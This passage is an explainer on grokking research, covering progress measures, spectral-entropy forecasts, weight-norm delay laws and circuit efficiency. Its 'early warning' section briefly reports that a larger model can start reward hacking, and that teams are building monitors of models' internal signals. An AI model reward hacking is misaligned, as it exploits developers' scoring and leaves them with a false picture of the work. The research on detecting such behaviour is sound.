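| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

During memorization, the network learns its training sums without using the key frequencies. Excluded loss falls along with training loss, because deleting those frequencies makes no difference yet.

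Over the next 8,000 epochs, the usual curves barely change. Excluded loss rises, however, so the network is relying less on memorization, and restricted loss begins to fall, so the generalizing circuit is improving. The sum of the squared weights also shrinks steadily. Nanda and colleagues took this as a sign that weight decay is driving the change, since the generalizing circuit can fit the data with smaller weights than memorization requires.

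Test accuracy still doesn't move, because the memorizing circuit adds noise to the logits on unseen sums. Suppose that for one test sum, the generalizing circuit puts the right answer's logit 5 ahead of a certain wrong answer's, but what remains of the memorizing circuit puts the wrong answer 8 ahead. The network gets the sum wrong. If the 5 grows to 6 and the 8 shrinks to 5, the network gets it right, though neither number has changed much. The generalizing circuit works the same way for every sum, so many test sums probably switch from wrong to right at around the same time. During cleanup, weight decay removes what is left of memorization, the sum of the squared weights falls more steeply, and test accuracy jumps.

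The circuit that the network ends up using improves over thousands of epochs, which is good evidence against pure luck. A network that wandered at random until it stumbled on a solution would not be expected to show this improvement beforehand. Nanda and colleagues found similar phases in other networks.

However, the process is less smooth than the three phases suggest. The restricted loss curve bends just as the jump begins. Another measure, the Gini coefficient, tracks how far a network's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, and it rises sharply only during cleanup. So the circuit itself is changing quickly while the noise is being removed. And when the training set was large enough to remove the delay, training and test loss still fell sharply together after some number of epochs. Leftover memorization cannot account for that drop, so it better explains why the improvement comes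 late than why it is sudden.

### The hope of an early warning

Large models sometimes change abruptly too. Nanda and colleagues point to a finding that making a model as little as 30% larger can cause it to start reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its developers score it instead of doing the task as intended. If a harmful behaviour like this depends on a circuit that forms gradually, alignment researchers might be able to use a progress measure to detect the circuit while the model still behaves well. The ordinary loss is a poor substitute because it doesn't show which ability is about to appear. In large language models, it often falls smoothly while scores on particular tests jump.

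The measures for modular addition could not have served as a warning. Restricted and excluded loss both require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. These frequencies differ from network to network, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five out of 56. Someone watching the training could look for frequencies that grow, but only if they already knew that the network would use waves to add. The Gini coefficient does not require the key frequencies, but it rises sharply only when test accuracy does, which is too late for a warning.

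Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply to small networks on one task. They also had no theory of how far a measure must move before the jump comes, so they could not predict when it would happen.

Repeating this kind of analysis on a large model is much harder. Anthropic's interpretability team tried for years to fully understand neural networks' mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proven difficult and that the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is concerned that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so it is developing monitors that check a model's internal signals directly for warning signs. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had announced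 a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. He thinks the field misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that much of the confusion came from fixable problems such as the design of one early image model. If he is right, finding the circuits in a large model may be easier than most researchers expected. But understanding a circuit is not enough to forecast when it will take over, since Nanda and colleagues understood theirs unusually well and still couldn't predict the jump.

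### Forecasts without reverse-engineering

Other researchers have looked for signs of grokking that don't depend on knowing the circuit. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used only the training loss. They had noticed that it oscillates in networks that later generalize, so they measured the strength of the oscillations over the first 400 steps. In one of their runs on modular addition, the network had fitted its training data by step 300 but took about 7,000 steps to generalize, so a forecast at step 400 would have come thousands of steps before the network generalized.

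Notsawo and colleagues trained transformers with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and drew two maps, one of the early wobble and one of the test accuracy after 10,000 steps. The maps looked similar, but this visual resemblance was their main evidence for the method, and they gave no rate of false alarms or missed cases. They also found that a high learning rate strengthens the wobble without necessarily leading to generalization. The method is meant to predict whether a network will generalize, not when. For simplicity, they counted every network that generalized as grokking, including those with little delay, so even a perfect match between the maps would not single out the delayed cases.

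They also found that more than 98% of the variation in the weights during training lay along two directions. That looks more like steady travel along a narrow path than a random walk in all the directions open to a network with 400,000 weights.

Another approach uses information theory, the mathematics of how much information a message or an object contains. According to *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), Branton DeMoss and colleagues measured a network's complexity during grokking by how far they could compress it. DeMoss's group also induced grokking by adding a penalty on complexity to the training. Truong and colleagues measured a network's internal signals instead of its weights, and also made numerical forecasts.

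Their measure is spectral entropy. Just before the output layer, a network represents each input as a list of numbers, 128 of them in this case. Across many inputs, these lists vary more in some directions than in others. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation that lie along each of d independent directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … ) / log d

With four directions, H is 1 if all four have equal shares of the variation, 0.5 if two split it equally, and 0 if one has all of it. A network that computes with a few waves needs only a few directions, so H should fall as the circuit forms. Researchers can compute H without knowing which waves the network uses, or whether it uses waves at all.

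Truong and colleagues trained ten one-layer transformers on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. The networks fitted their training data within about 500 steps and generalized after 14,360 on average. In the meantime, the entropy H fell from about 0.78 to 0.609, which by the formula is equivalent to going from 44 equally used directions to 19. In five further runs, they measured how closely the main directions lined up with waves in the sum a + b. The match improved throughout the plateau as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 between the two. This further supports gradual build-up, using a measure that does not rely on a finished network's key frequencies.

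Forecasting worked less well. Truong and colleagues fitted a formula to the number of steps remaining until the jump:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At H = 0.70, for example, the formula gives about 4,700 steps until the jump. But the 95% range for a single run is roughly 6,000 steps either way, so the jump could be imminent or more than 10,000 steps off. The formula accounts for 54% of the variation in the remaining time, while weight norm accounted for only 7% in a similar comparison. The comparison left out the simplest predictor, the number of steps the network has already trained.

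The paper's headline figure, an average error of 4.1%, applies to forecasts made one step before the jump. The error is a percentage of the total time to generalize, and nearly all of that time has passed by then, so someone who predicted at every step that the jump was about to happen would also score almost perfectly at that moment. Truong and colleagues also report an average advance warning of 12,370 steps, counted from the first step at which the forecast came within 20% of the true time. Nobody could identify that step until the jump had happened.

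The threshold involves hindsight as well, because 0.609 is the average entropy of the ten networks when they generalized. In the five further runs, three networks generalized while their entropy was still above the threshold. The threshold also varies by task, and was 0.655 for permutations of five objects, so a user would have to calibrate it on networks that had already grokked the same task. On the permutation task, the test for a rapid fall in entropy gave a signal before generalization in only five of ten networks. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to how soon these networks generalized, which left little time for a test that compares measurements 1,000 steps apart.

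They also tried to slow the fall in entropy directly, by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each example's own during training. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps on average, and by about 8,300 when they also kept the weight norm on its usual course. They acknowledge that the mixing may have disturbed training in other ways. All ten networks in the first version of the experiment eventually generalized.

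Entropy can also fall without generalization following. Truong and colleagues trained a plain MLP on addition modulo 41, and its entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold for the transformers. Its test accuracy stayed near zero throughout 80,000 training steps. The directions it had concentrated on were almost unrelated to the waves that solve the task.

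## The view that weight norm sets the delay

Nanda and colleagues could track a circuit as it formed, but they had no formula for how long that would take. In 2022, a group at MIT tried to derive the time from theory. They first studied how a network arranges the numbers it adds, and then its weight norm.

### Waiting for the right arrangement

Liu and colleagues studied a simplified network that represents each number as a point, adds the two inputs' points, and passes the sum to a decoder, a small MLP that turns it into an answer. The task was ordinary addition, without remainders.

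Whether such a network gets new sums right depends on where it puts the points. Suppose it trains on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 2 + 2 and 1 + 2. The sums 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 have the same answer. If the decoder gives different outputs for different totals, it gets both right only when the two totals coincide, which puts 1 midway between 0 and 2. Likewise, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 put 2 midway between 1 and 3. The four numbers are then evenly spaced on a line, so 0 + 3 gives the same total as 1 + 2. The decoder already outputs 3 for that total, so it gets 0 + 3 right without having trained on it.

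Every pair of training sums with the same answer adds an equation like these. With enough equations, even spacing on a line is the only solution. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that this becomes likely once the training set contains about 40% of the possible sums. The networks they trained showed a transition at about the same point. This explains well why there is a minimum training set size, because below it the data do not determine where all the numbers belong.

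To estimate the time, they replaced the real loss with a simpler one that measures the distance between totals that should be equal. Under this loss, departures from even spacing shrink exponentially. If the slowest one shrinks at a rate r, the wait is about 1/(ηr) steps, where η is the learning rate. Below the minimum amount of data, r is usually zero and the network never generalizes. Above it, r grows with more data, so the wait gets shorter. Real networks followed this trend, but the numbers matched only roughly, perhaps because the simpler loss ignores the decoder.

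The decoder matters because it can memorize. When Liu and colleagues varied the learning rates and the decoder's weight decay, a decoder that learned much faster than the points could move fitted the training sums to whatever arrangement the points had. Grokking occurred at settings between those that produced prompt generalization and those that produced only memorization. The theory of the points leaves out this competition, so it gives the time needed to arrange the points but doesn't explain why the network fits its training data so much earlier.

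### The L and the U

Three members of the group then studied the size, or norm, of a network's weights. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes the weights by their norm and their direction, meaning the proportions between them. The weights 6 and 8, for example, have the same direction as 3 and 4 but twice the norm.

For each norm w, they looked for the direction with the lowest training loss by training the network and rescaling its weights back to norm w after every step. The resulting training loss is the reduced training loss at w. The reduced test loss is the same network's test loss, which they did not try to minimize. Plotting both losses against w summarizes a landscape with hundreds of thousands of dimensions in two simple curves.

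The curve for training loss is L-shaped. It falls as the weight norm grows, then stays near zero because a network with large weights can fit the training data in many ways. The curve for test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point around a moderate norm, w_c. Test loss is high below this range because the network can't fit even the training data, and high above it because training usually arrives at a solution that memorizes. The weight settings with a norm of about w_c form a shell around zero, known as the Goldilocks zone.

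Liu and colleagues call this mismatch the LU mechanism and consider it the cause of grokking. A network that starts outside the shell, with a norm w₀ larger than w_c, soon reaches nearby weights that fit the training data. The training loss is almost flat there, so it hardly moves the weights, and only weight decay still pulls them inwards.

The length of the delay follows from the AdamW rule. If the loss has no effect, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay. After t steps, the norm is

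w = w₀ × (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w₀ × e^(−ηλt)

Setting w equal to w_c and solving for t gives

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the norm halves in ln 2 / 0.001, or about 693 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, halving takes about 6,930 steps. The starting norm matters much less because the delay grows with its logarithm. A network that starts at four times w_c takes only twice as long to reach w_c as one that starts at two times w_c.

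The formula gives an infinite delay without weight decay, but Power and colleagues' division run generalized without any. Liu and colleagues allow for other, implicit pressures towards small weights, but have no formula for the strength of those pressures.

### Tests on a copying task and on addition

They first tested the mechanism on an artificial task, in which a "student" network learned to copy a "teacher" network with random weights. Both networks had the same layout, with five inputs and five outputs. The student was trained on 100 examples and tested on 100 others. An answer counted as correct if its error was below 0.01.

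The student's two curves had the predicted shapes, and its test loss was lowest near the standard starting norm. When the student started with weights half the standard size, it generalized quickly at every weight decay. When it started with weights double the standard size, it never generalized without weight decay, grokked with a weight decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a weight decay of 1. Between weight decays of 0.03 and 1, the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy didn't depend on it. These results agree with the formula, but the task suits the theory unusually well because the teacher itself had standard weights, so a good solution was certain to exist at that norm.

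Addition modulo 113 is a harder test because nobody chose the norm of its solution. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of transformer as Nanda and colleagues and again found the L and U curves. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. This relation held for each set of random starting weights, though some sets consistently took longer to generalize than others. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) also reports longer delays on modular addition with weaker weight decay or larger starting weights.

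In another run, Liu and colleagues started the transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and held it there by rescaling the weights after every step. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the delay nearly disappeared. Because Liu and colleagues changed the norm directly instead of only observing it, this result is stronger evidence than the curves.

### Why arithmetic groks with ordinary starting weights

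Standard starting weights are usually no larger than w_c, and Liu and colleagues say this is why grokking is rare. They had to enlarge the starting weights to produce it with images, film reviews and molecules. Modular addition groks without enlarged starting weights, so the theory has to explain why the weights become too large in that task.

Their reason is that w_c depends on how the network represents the numbers. When the points representing them are placed randomly, the decoder has to learn on the order of p² separate sums, where p is the modulus, instead of the approximately p totals it has to learn when the points are well arranged. For p = 113, that is 12,769 cases instead of about a hundred, and the larger task requires larger weights. The network begins with random points, so it has to increase its norm to memorize the sums, which makes the norm far too large for the well-arranged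 solution. In the transformer, the norm did rise at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, and fell below its starting value when the network generalized.

Liu and colleagues worked out the route in the simplified network for ordinary addition, using points that were part random and part evenly spaced. At a large norm, the decoder fits the training data about equally well with tidy and messy points, so training hardly tidies them. As weight decay shrinks the norm, the decoder eventually reaches a boundary where it can no longer fit messy points. From then on, only tidier points let it keep the training loss low with smaller weights, and the network moves along this boundary until it generalizes. If the points and the decoder have the same learning rate η, the total time is

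t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

Here L is how far the logarithm of the norm has to fall, h is how much messiness has to be removed, and θ is the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. The term h tan θ is the extra time needed to remove the messiness. More training data lowers θ, which shortens the delay. With 45 or 55 training examples, the boundary led to the generalizing solution, but with 35 or fewer it stopped short, so the network could never reach that solution.

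This account combines the two MIT theories. Weight decay pushes the points to rearrange, and the training data determine whether they can reach the right arrangement. The account also explains why grokking is so dramatic in arithmetic, where test accuracy goes from near chance to near perfect as the points become ordered. But the formula with θ comes from the simplified network, and the main evidence that the account applies to the transformer is that the norm rises and then falls.

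### Checking the formula against measured norms

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, measured the norms that the formula requires. They counted the delay from the moment of memorization and used the squared norm V:

delay ∝ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (ηλ)

V_mem is the value at memorization, and V_post is the value after generalization. They proved upper and lower bounds of this form, assuming, among other things, that the network behaves almost like a linear model once it fits the training data. If weight decay acts alone, the constant of proportionality is one half, because squaring the norm doubles its logarithm.

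They trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, with a learning rate of 0.001 and ten runs for each weight decay value. The last column of the table gives the delay multiplied by λ and divided by ln(V_mem/V_post). If weight decay acted alone, this value would be 500 in every row.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized late | Average steps to generalize | Norm-adjusted time |
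| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 | – | – |

The adjusted times are all within 25% of 500, which is impressive for a calculation with no fitted constants. But they fall steadily from 625 to 434 as weight decay rises from 0.1 to 1. The delay shrank about 1.4 times as much as the formula predicts, so something other than the norm must also have changed.

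Grokking may still be possible at a weight decay of 0.01, because Truong and colleagues stopped those runs after 15,000 steps, when the squared norm had fallen by only a fifth. If it had to fall as far as in the successful runs, the formula predicts generalization at around 100,000 steps. At 5.0, weight decay overwhelmed learning and the networks never memorized. The formula cannot account for the three runs at 2.0 that generalized late. Their squared norm was about the same at memorization as afterwards, so the formula predicts almost no delay, but they took more than 40,000 steps in total.

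Other comparisons were also mixed. Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, the measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. On sparse parity, where the norm was lower at memorization than at the end, the networks generalized without a delay, as the theory requires. The formula failed more clearly on the learning rate, which enters it in the same way as weight decay, so a rate twenty times smaller should make the delay about twenty times longer. Lowering the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 raised the average time to generalize from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 119. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorization may also depend on the learning rate. But to explain the missing factor of six this way, a tenfold fall in V would have to become a millionfold fall.

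Multiplication is another problem for the formula. Modulo 97, the delay was 3,320 steps for multiplication and 950 for addition. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the network's larger norm after it memorizes the multiplication table, but the formula uses the logarithm of the norms, so the measured values account for a factor of only about 1.2. The difference in delay is odd in any case, because apart from its zeros, the multiplication table has the same pattern as an addition table.

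One source of error may be the derivation's assumption that the training loss has no effect. With a weight decay of 1, the gap between V and its final value shrank by about 0.14% per step. Truong and colleagues compare this with 0.1% and conclude that AdamW speeds up the decay. But shrinking every weight by 0.1% shrinks the squared norm by 0.2%, so the norm fell more slowly than it would under weight decay alone, evidently because the training loss was still slowing the decay.

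They also used the formula to forecast the delay, estimating V_post from the first 100 steps after memorization. Over 60 runs with identical settings, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too long. The actual delays varied by only about 19% from run to run, so anyone who knew the average delay could have made better forecasts by always guessing it.

### Is there a fixed norm at which networks generalize?

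If generalization happens in a shell around w_c, networks trained on the same task should generalize at about the same norm. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MLPs on modular addition. With a modulus of 59, the norm at generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table. With a weight decay of 3, a tenfold change in learning rate changed the time to generalize sevenfold but left the norm at about 49. The theory predicts this if the learning rate affects how quickly a network reaches the shell but not where the shell is.

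But the norm at generalization fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 at a weight decay of 0.3 to 55 at 1 and 49 at 3. So w_c does not depend on the task alone. When Truong and colleagues held the norm at other values throughout training, the networks still generalized, but after very different delays.

When only the initial weights were made smaller, the norm returned to its usual course and the networks generalized at about the usual time. The simplest version of the LU mechanism, in which starting with small weights always avoids the delay, therefore fails for modular addition. The result is still consistent with the version in which representations change, because memorizing the sums increases the norm whatever its initial value.

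### A model with an exact clock

In a linear model, researchers can calculate the effect of weight decay exactly. Suppose a model predicts y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the true rule is y = x₁, and x₂ happens to be zero in every training example. Training soon brings the coefficient a close to 1. The training loss doesn't depend on b, so only weight decay changes it. If b starts at 1, the model gets the training examples right but is wrong on new inputs where x₂ is not zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, b shrinks by 0.1% per step, so it halves every 693 steps and falls below 0.05 after about 3,000. If b starts at 10, this takes about 5,300 steps.

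Xu and colleagues proved a delay of the same form for linear regression. It is inversely proportional to weight decay but grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) extends this account to linear models with any number of weights. Some changes to the weights affect predictions on the training data, and some affect no predictions at all. Others, like the change in b, affect predictions only on new inputs. Kim calls the directions of these last changes the grokking subspace and proves that the slow part of the fall in test loss comes only from changes in these directions.

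The speed of the clock also depends on the optimizer. Many optimizers use momentum, which means that each step includes a fraction β of the previous one. Kim's formula for gradient descent with momentum is

t ≈ ((1 − β) / (ηλ)) × ln(starting error / tolerated error)

where the errors are distances within the grokking subspace. This applies when the penalty on large weights is part of the loss. Momentum then accumulates the small pulls towards zero, and with β = 0.9 they add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten times a single pull. If weight decay instead acts separately from the loss, as in AdamW, the factor 1 − β disappears and the wait is ten times as long.

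Kim's simulations of a linear model matched the formulas almost perfectly, which checks the algebra but doesn't show whether the formulas hold for real networks. For a more realistic test, Kim trained a small nonlinear network on 158 of the 289 sums modulo 17, with initial weights five times their standard size. The network fitted the training data after about 400 steps and reached 90% test accuracy after about 10,500. Kim then tried 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, all with the same initial weights and training data. Among the runs that reached 90% within the time limit, the time they took was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

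The match in timing does not confirm the whole mechanism. Kim identified the grokking subspace at step 2,000 and tracked the weights along it, but the weights shrank several times more slowly than he expected from the test loss. He takes this as a sign that the network was learning new features, so the directions that mattered were changing, whereas the linear theory assumes they are fixed. The theory also doesn't cover AdamW's rescaled steps or grokking without weight decay, and the smooth fall in loss it describes is not enough to explain a sudden jump in accuracy.

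## The view that generalizing circuits win because they are more efficient

The weight norm theories calculate how long a network's total weight norm takes to shrink, but they don't explain what the weights are doing in the meantime. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) divided that total between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit and compared their efficiency, which they defined as the size of the logits a circuit produces for a given weight norm. They argued that with enough training data the generalizing circuit is more efficient, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

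### Earlier versions of the idea

Rohin Shah had made a similar guess in 2021, when he summarized the first grokking results in his Alignment Newsletter issue *Building agents that know how to experiment*. He reasoned that a function that memorizes every example is very complicated, so training might only get it to put a probability of about 0.95 on each right answer. The true rule is simpler, and training could easily push it to 0.99, so switching to the rule would lower the loss even after training accuracy had reached 100%. Shah supposed that the network found the rule by wandering at random. Two years later, in the comments on *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, the post that announced the paper, he wrote that he had been wrong about this, because the generalizing circuit develops smoothly. He still held that memorization would give less confident predictions.

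In a speculative appendix, Nanda and colleagues argued that the complexity of memorization grows with the training set while the complexity of the rule does not, so memorization must become more complex than the rule once the training set is large enough. They added that the two must be compared at the same training loss, because larger weights can lower the loss of any solution. Shah calls the DeepMind paper "an elaboration, formalization, and confirmation" of this theory.

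In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) described training as the growth of several patterns, each improving along an S-shaped curve. A fast pattern overfits, and a slow one generalizes well and eventually prevails because the network's inductive biases favour it. Their model of training also includes a quick rule of thumb that generalizes. Making this rule stronger and the slow pattern weaker turns grokking into double descent. They found such a rule in a network trained on division modulo 97, which learned early that zero divided by anything is zero. This briefly raised test accuracy above chance, before memorization pushed accuracy on the other test examples below chance.

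They also trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps. The networks needed more width to reach high test accuracy than to fit the training data, so a form of grokking can occur as network size increases, rather than training time. But the model assumes that the network favours the slow pattern without explaining why. Varma and colleagues proposed a reason for this preference that they could measure.

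### Why a network keeps changing after it fits the data

On this view, grokking occurs because a network can learn both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and the generalizing circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues prove that once a circuit's outputs are correct on every training example, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the training loss. The loss therefore always pushes the logits up. Larger logits ordinarily require larger weights, which weight decay pushes down. The benefit of larger logits also shrinks quickly. If there are 113 possible answers and the wrong ones have a logit of 0, raising the right answer's logit from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.56 to 0.005. Raising it from 10 to 15 lowers the loss by only another 0.005, while the weight decay penalty keeps growing, so at some point the two pressures balance.

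Suppose the network has both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit. On a training example, both raise the logit of the correct answer, and the loss depends only on their combined contribution. The network could lower the memorizing circuit's contribution by 1 and raise the generalizing circuit's by 1 without changing its training loss. If the generalizing circuit needs less norm to produce that logit, the exchange makes the weights smaller. Training makes many tiny exchanges like this while the training curve stays flat. On unseen examples, however, the two circuits disagree, and the generalizing circuit eventually outweighs the memorizing one.

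Generalization is delayed because the generalizing circuit forms more slowly than the memorizing one. If both formed equally fast, the network would rely on the generalizing circuit from the beginning.

Varma and colleagues apply the same scheme to the *Omnigrok* experiments, in which Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images and film reviews by enlarging the starting weights. They expect that these tasks have efficient generalizing circuits, which normally form too quickly for a delay to appear, and that large starting weights slow their formation. Shah wrote that he didn't know why large weights would have this effect. A commenter suggested that Adam takes steps of about the same size regardless of weight size, so large weights take longer to change. That would slow both the memorizing and the generalizing circuits, and perhaps make a small gap between them long enough to notice.

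### A simulation with two circuits

To check that the three ingredients are enough, Varma and colleagues built a model with no neural network in it. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table. Both tables give the right answer on training examples. On test examples, the generalizing table gives the right answer and the memorizing table gives a wrong one. Training adjusts only how strongly each table counts:

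logits = w_G × (generalizing table) + w_M × (memorizing table)

On a training example, the right answer gets a logit of w_G + w_M. On a test example, the right answer gets w_G and the memorized wrong answer gets w_M, so the model is right when w_G is larger than w_M.

To control how fast each circuit learned, they made its strength the product of two numbers and trained those instead, an idea they took from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. The slope for each number is proportional to the other number. The first number began at 0 for both circuits. The second began at 1 for the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 for the generalizing one. At the start, the generalizing circuit's first number therefore grew 200 times more slowly, and its strength, the product of the two, grew 40,000 times more slowly.

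Efficiency enters through the norm. At strength 1, the generalizing circuit has norm P_G and the memorizing circuit P_M. At strength w, the norm is

w^(1/κ) × P

This formula comes from a property of MLPs with ReLU neurons and no constant terms. In such a network with κ layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the outputs by c^κ. With two layers, for example, doubling the weights quadruples the logits. Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2 and ran the model three times:

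| Run | P_G | P_M | Speed of learning | Test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three ingredients | 1 | 2 | generalizing circuit slower | high, then falls late |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4 | 2 | generalizing circuit slower | stays high |
| Equal speed | 1 | 2 | equal | falls together with training loss |

In the first run, the generalizing circuit began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500. It then took over from the memorizing circuit, and the total norm fell. Removing either the generalizing circuit's efficiency or its slow growth eliminated the delayed improvement. A task without a generalizing circuit did not need to be simulated, since nothing could then raise test accuracy.

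The simulation shows that the ingredients are sufficient, but they were built into it by hand, so it provides no evidence that real networks have them. It also produces a sharper jump than real training does, because all test examples switch from wrong to right at the moment w_G overtakes w_M. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Varma said that real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalizing circuit produces more confident outputs on some examples than on others.

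### Winner takes all, or a mixture

Should the final network contain only the more efficient circuit, or some of both? Varma and colleagues answer this for their model in a theorem, which they number D.4. It covers any number of circuits that produce the same logits on the training data. It also allows other penalties than ordinary weight decay, and other training losses as long as they are smooth and cannot fall without limit. With ordinary weight decay, which penalizes the squared norm, there are two cases:

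- If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit has any strength at the minimum of the loss.
- If κ is between 0 and 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

The reason is that the squared norm grows as w^(2/κ). If κ is above 2, each additional unit of logit from a circuit adds less to the squared norm than the one before, so the norm is smallest when the best circuit produces the entire logit. If κ is below 2, each additional unit adds more. The first unit from an unused circuit then adds almost nothing, so the norm is smallest when every circuit contributes at least a little.

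The simulation uses κ = 1.2, so the exponent is −2.4/0.8 = −3, and each circuit's strength is proportional to the inverse cube of its norm. With norms of 1 for the generalizing circuit and 2 for the memorizing circuit, the relative strengths are 1/1³ = 1 and 1/2³ = 1/8. The generalizing circuit therefore ends up eight times as strong.

A comparison of costs confirms this. Suppose the combined logit on training examples has to be 9. The table gives the total squared norm for several ways of dividing it, and repeats the calculation with κ = 3 to show the other case:

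| Generalizing strength | Memorizing strength | Cost at κ = 1.2 | Cost at κ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 17.3 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 61.3 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 1 | **36.0** | 8.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | **4.3** |

At κ = 1.2, the eight-to-one mixture has a lower total of loss and weight penalty than pure generalization. It also gets every unseen example right, with a logit of 8 for the right answer and 1 for the memorized wrong one. But its loss is higher on test examples (0.037) than on training examples (0.014), because the remaining memorization helps only on training examples. Varma told Filan that the theory predicts a small gap like this even with plenty of data, and that real networks have one. He thought of this prediction only after writing the paper, when he already knew about the gap.

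The value 1.2 has little support. No network has 1.2 layers, and by the reasoning behind the formula, any MLP with two or more layers should fall under the winner-takes-all case. Varma and colleagues chose the model for its simplicity and relied on experiments to determine which case applies. Shah wrote in a comment on the announcement post that they had at first expected real circuits to follow the power law, but that "basically every piece of evidence" seemed to falsify it, and that their attempts at numerical predictions "fell pretty flat". The theorem is best read as showing that both outcomes are possible.

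### How the amount of data decides the winner

Varma and colleagues use the size of the training set to explain why the generalizing circuit should be more efficient than the memorizing one.

When a network is trained with weight decay, adding an example to its dataset cannot, on average, make the trained network more efficient. If the network trained on the larger dataset were more efficient, it would also have been the better solution for the smaller one, and training should have found it there. Whether efficiency falls depends on whether the original network already gets the new example right. A generalizing circuit does, so it needs no change and no additional norm. A memorizing circuit almost always gets the example wrong and has to store it, which takes more norm for the same logits.

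Memorization therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the efficiency of generalization stays the same. With fewer than five examples, say, memorization is probably more efficient. The critical dataset size is the size at which the two are equally efficient. A network trained on much more data than this should grok, while one trained on much less should keep memorizing however long it trains. For some tasks, even the full set of possible inputs may be smaller than the critical size.

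As a simplified example, suppose that to produce a given logit, a memorizing circuit needs 2 units of squared norm for each example it stores, and a generalizing circuit needs 2,400 units in total. With D examples, the memorizing circuit needs 2D units, so the two circuits need the same amount at D = 1,200, and the generalizing circuit needs less above that.

Now add weight decay of strength α. Two circuits with the same logits have the same training loss, so the difference between their total losses is

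α × (2D − 2,400)

Multiplying α by ten also multiplies this difference by ten, but its sign still changes at 1,200 examples. Weight decay affects how strongly training favours the better circuit, and therefore how long the switch takes, but not which circuit is better. The critical dataset size should therefore be the same for any weight decay above zero.

This prediction is unusually risky, because one might well expect stronger weight decay to let a network generalize from less data. Stronger weight decay makes a network settle at smaller logits, so the crossover stays the same only if the circuit that needs less parameter norm to produce large logits also needs less to produce small ones. This is true by construction in the model, since both circuits have the same κ.

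For addition modulo 113, Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 sums, or about 12%. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30%. The smallest training sets on which researchers had seen grokking were well above the critical size, probably because the wait becomes impractically long as the training set shrinks toward that size. Varma and colleagues also used the critical size to make two more predictions, and they observed both. A network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it trains further on a dataset well below the critical size (ungrokking), and a new network trained on a dataset close to that size may generalize only partly (semi-grokking).

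### Measuring the efficiency of real circuits

They tested the basic claim about efficiency on one-layer transformers, with the same task and nearly the same set-up as Nanda and colleagues. Since a grokking network contains both circuits, they trained networks that would each contain only one.

To get networks that only memorized, they replaced all the answers in the training data with random ones, which follow no rule and so can only be stored. To get networks that only generalized, they trained on large parts of the true table and checked that the waves of the angle-adding algorithm made up more than 95% of the norm of the logits. They varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random seed, which sets the starting weights. For each finished network they recorded the weight norm and the logit of the right answer, then sorted the networks into six groups by logit.

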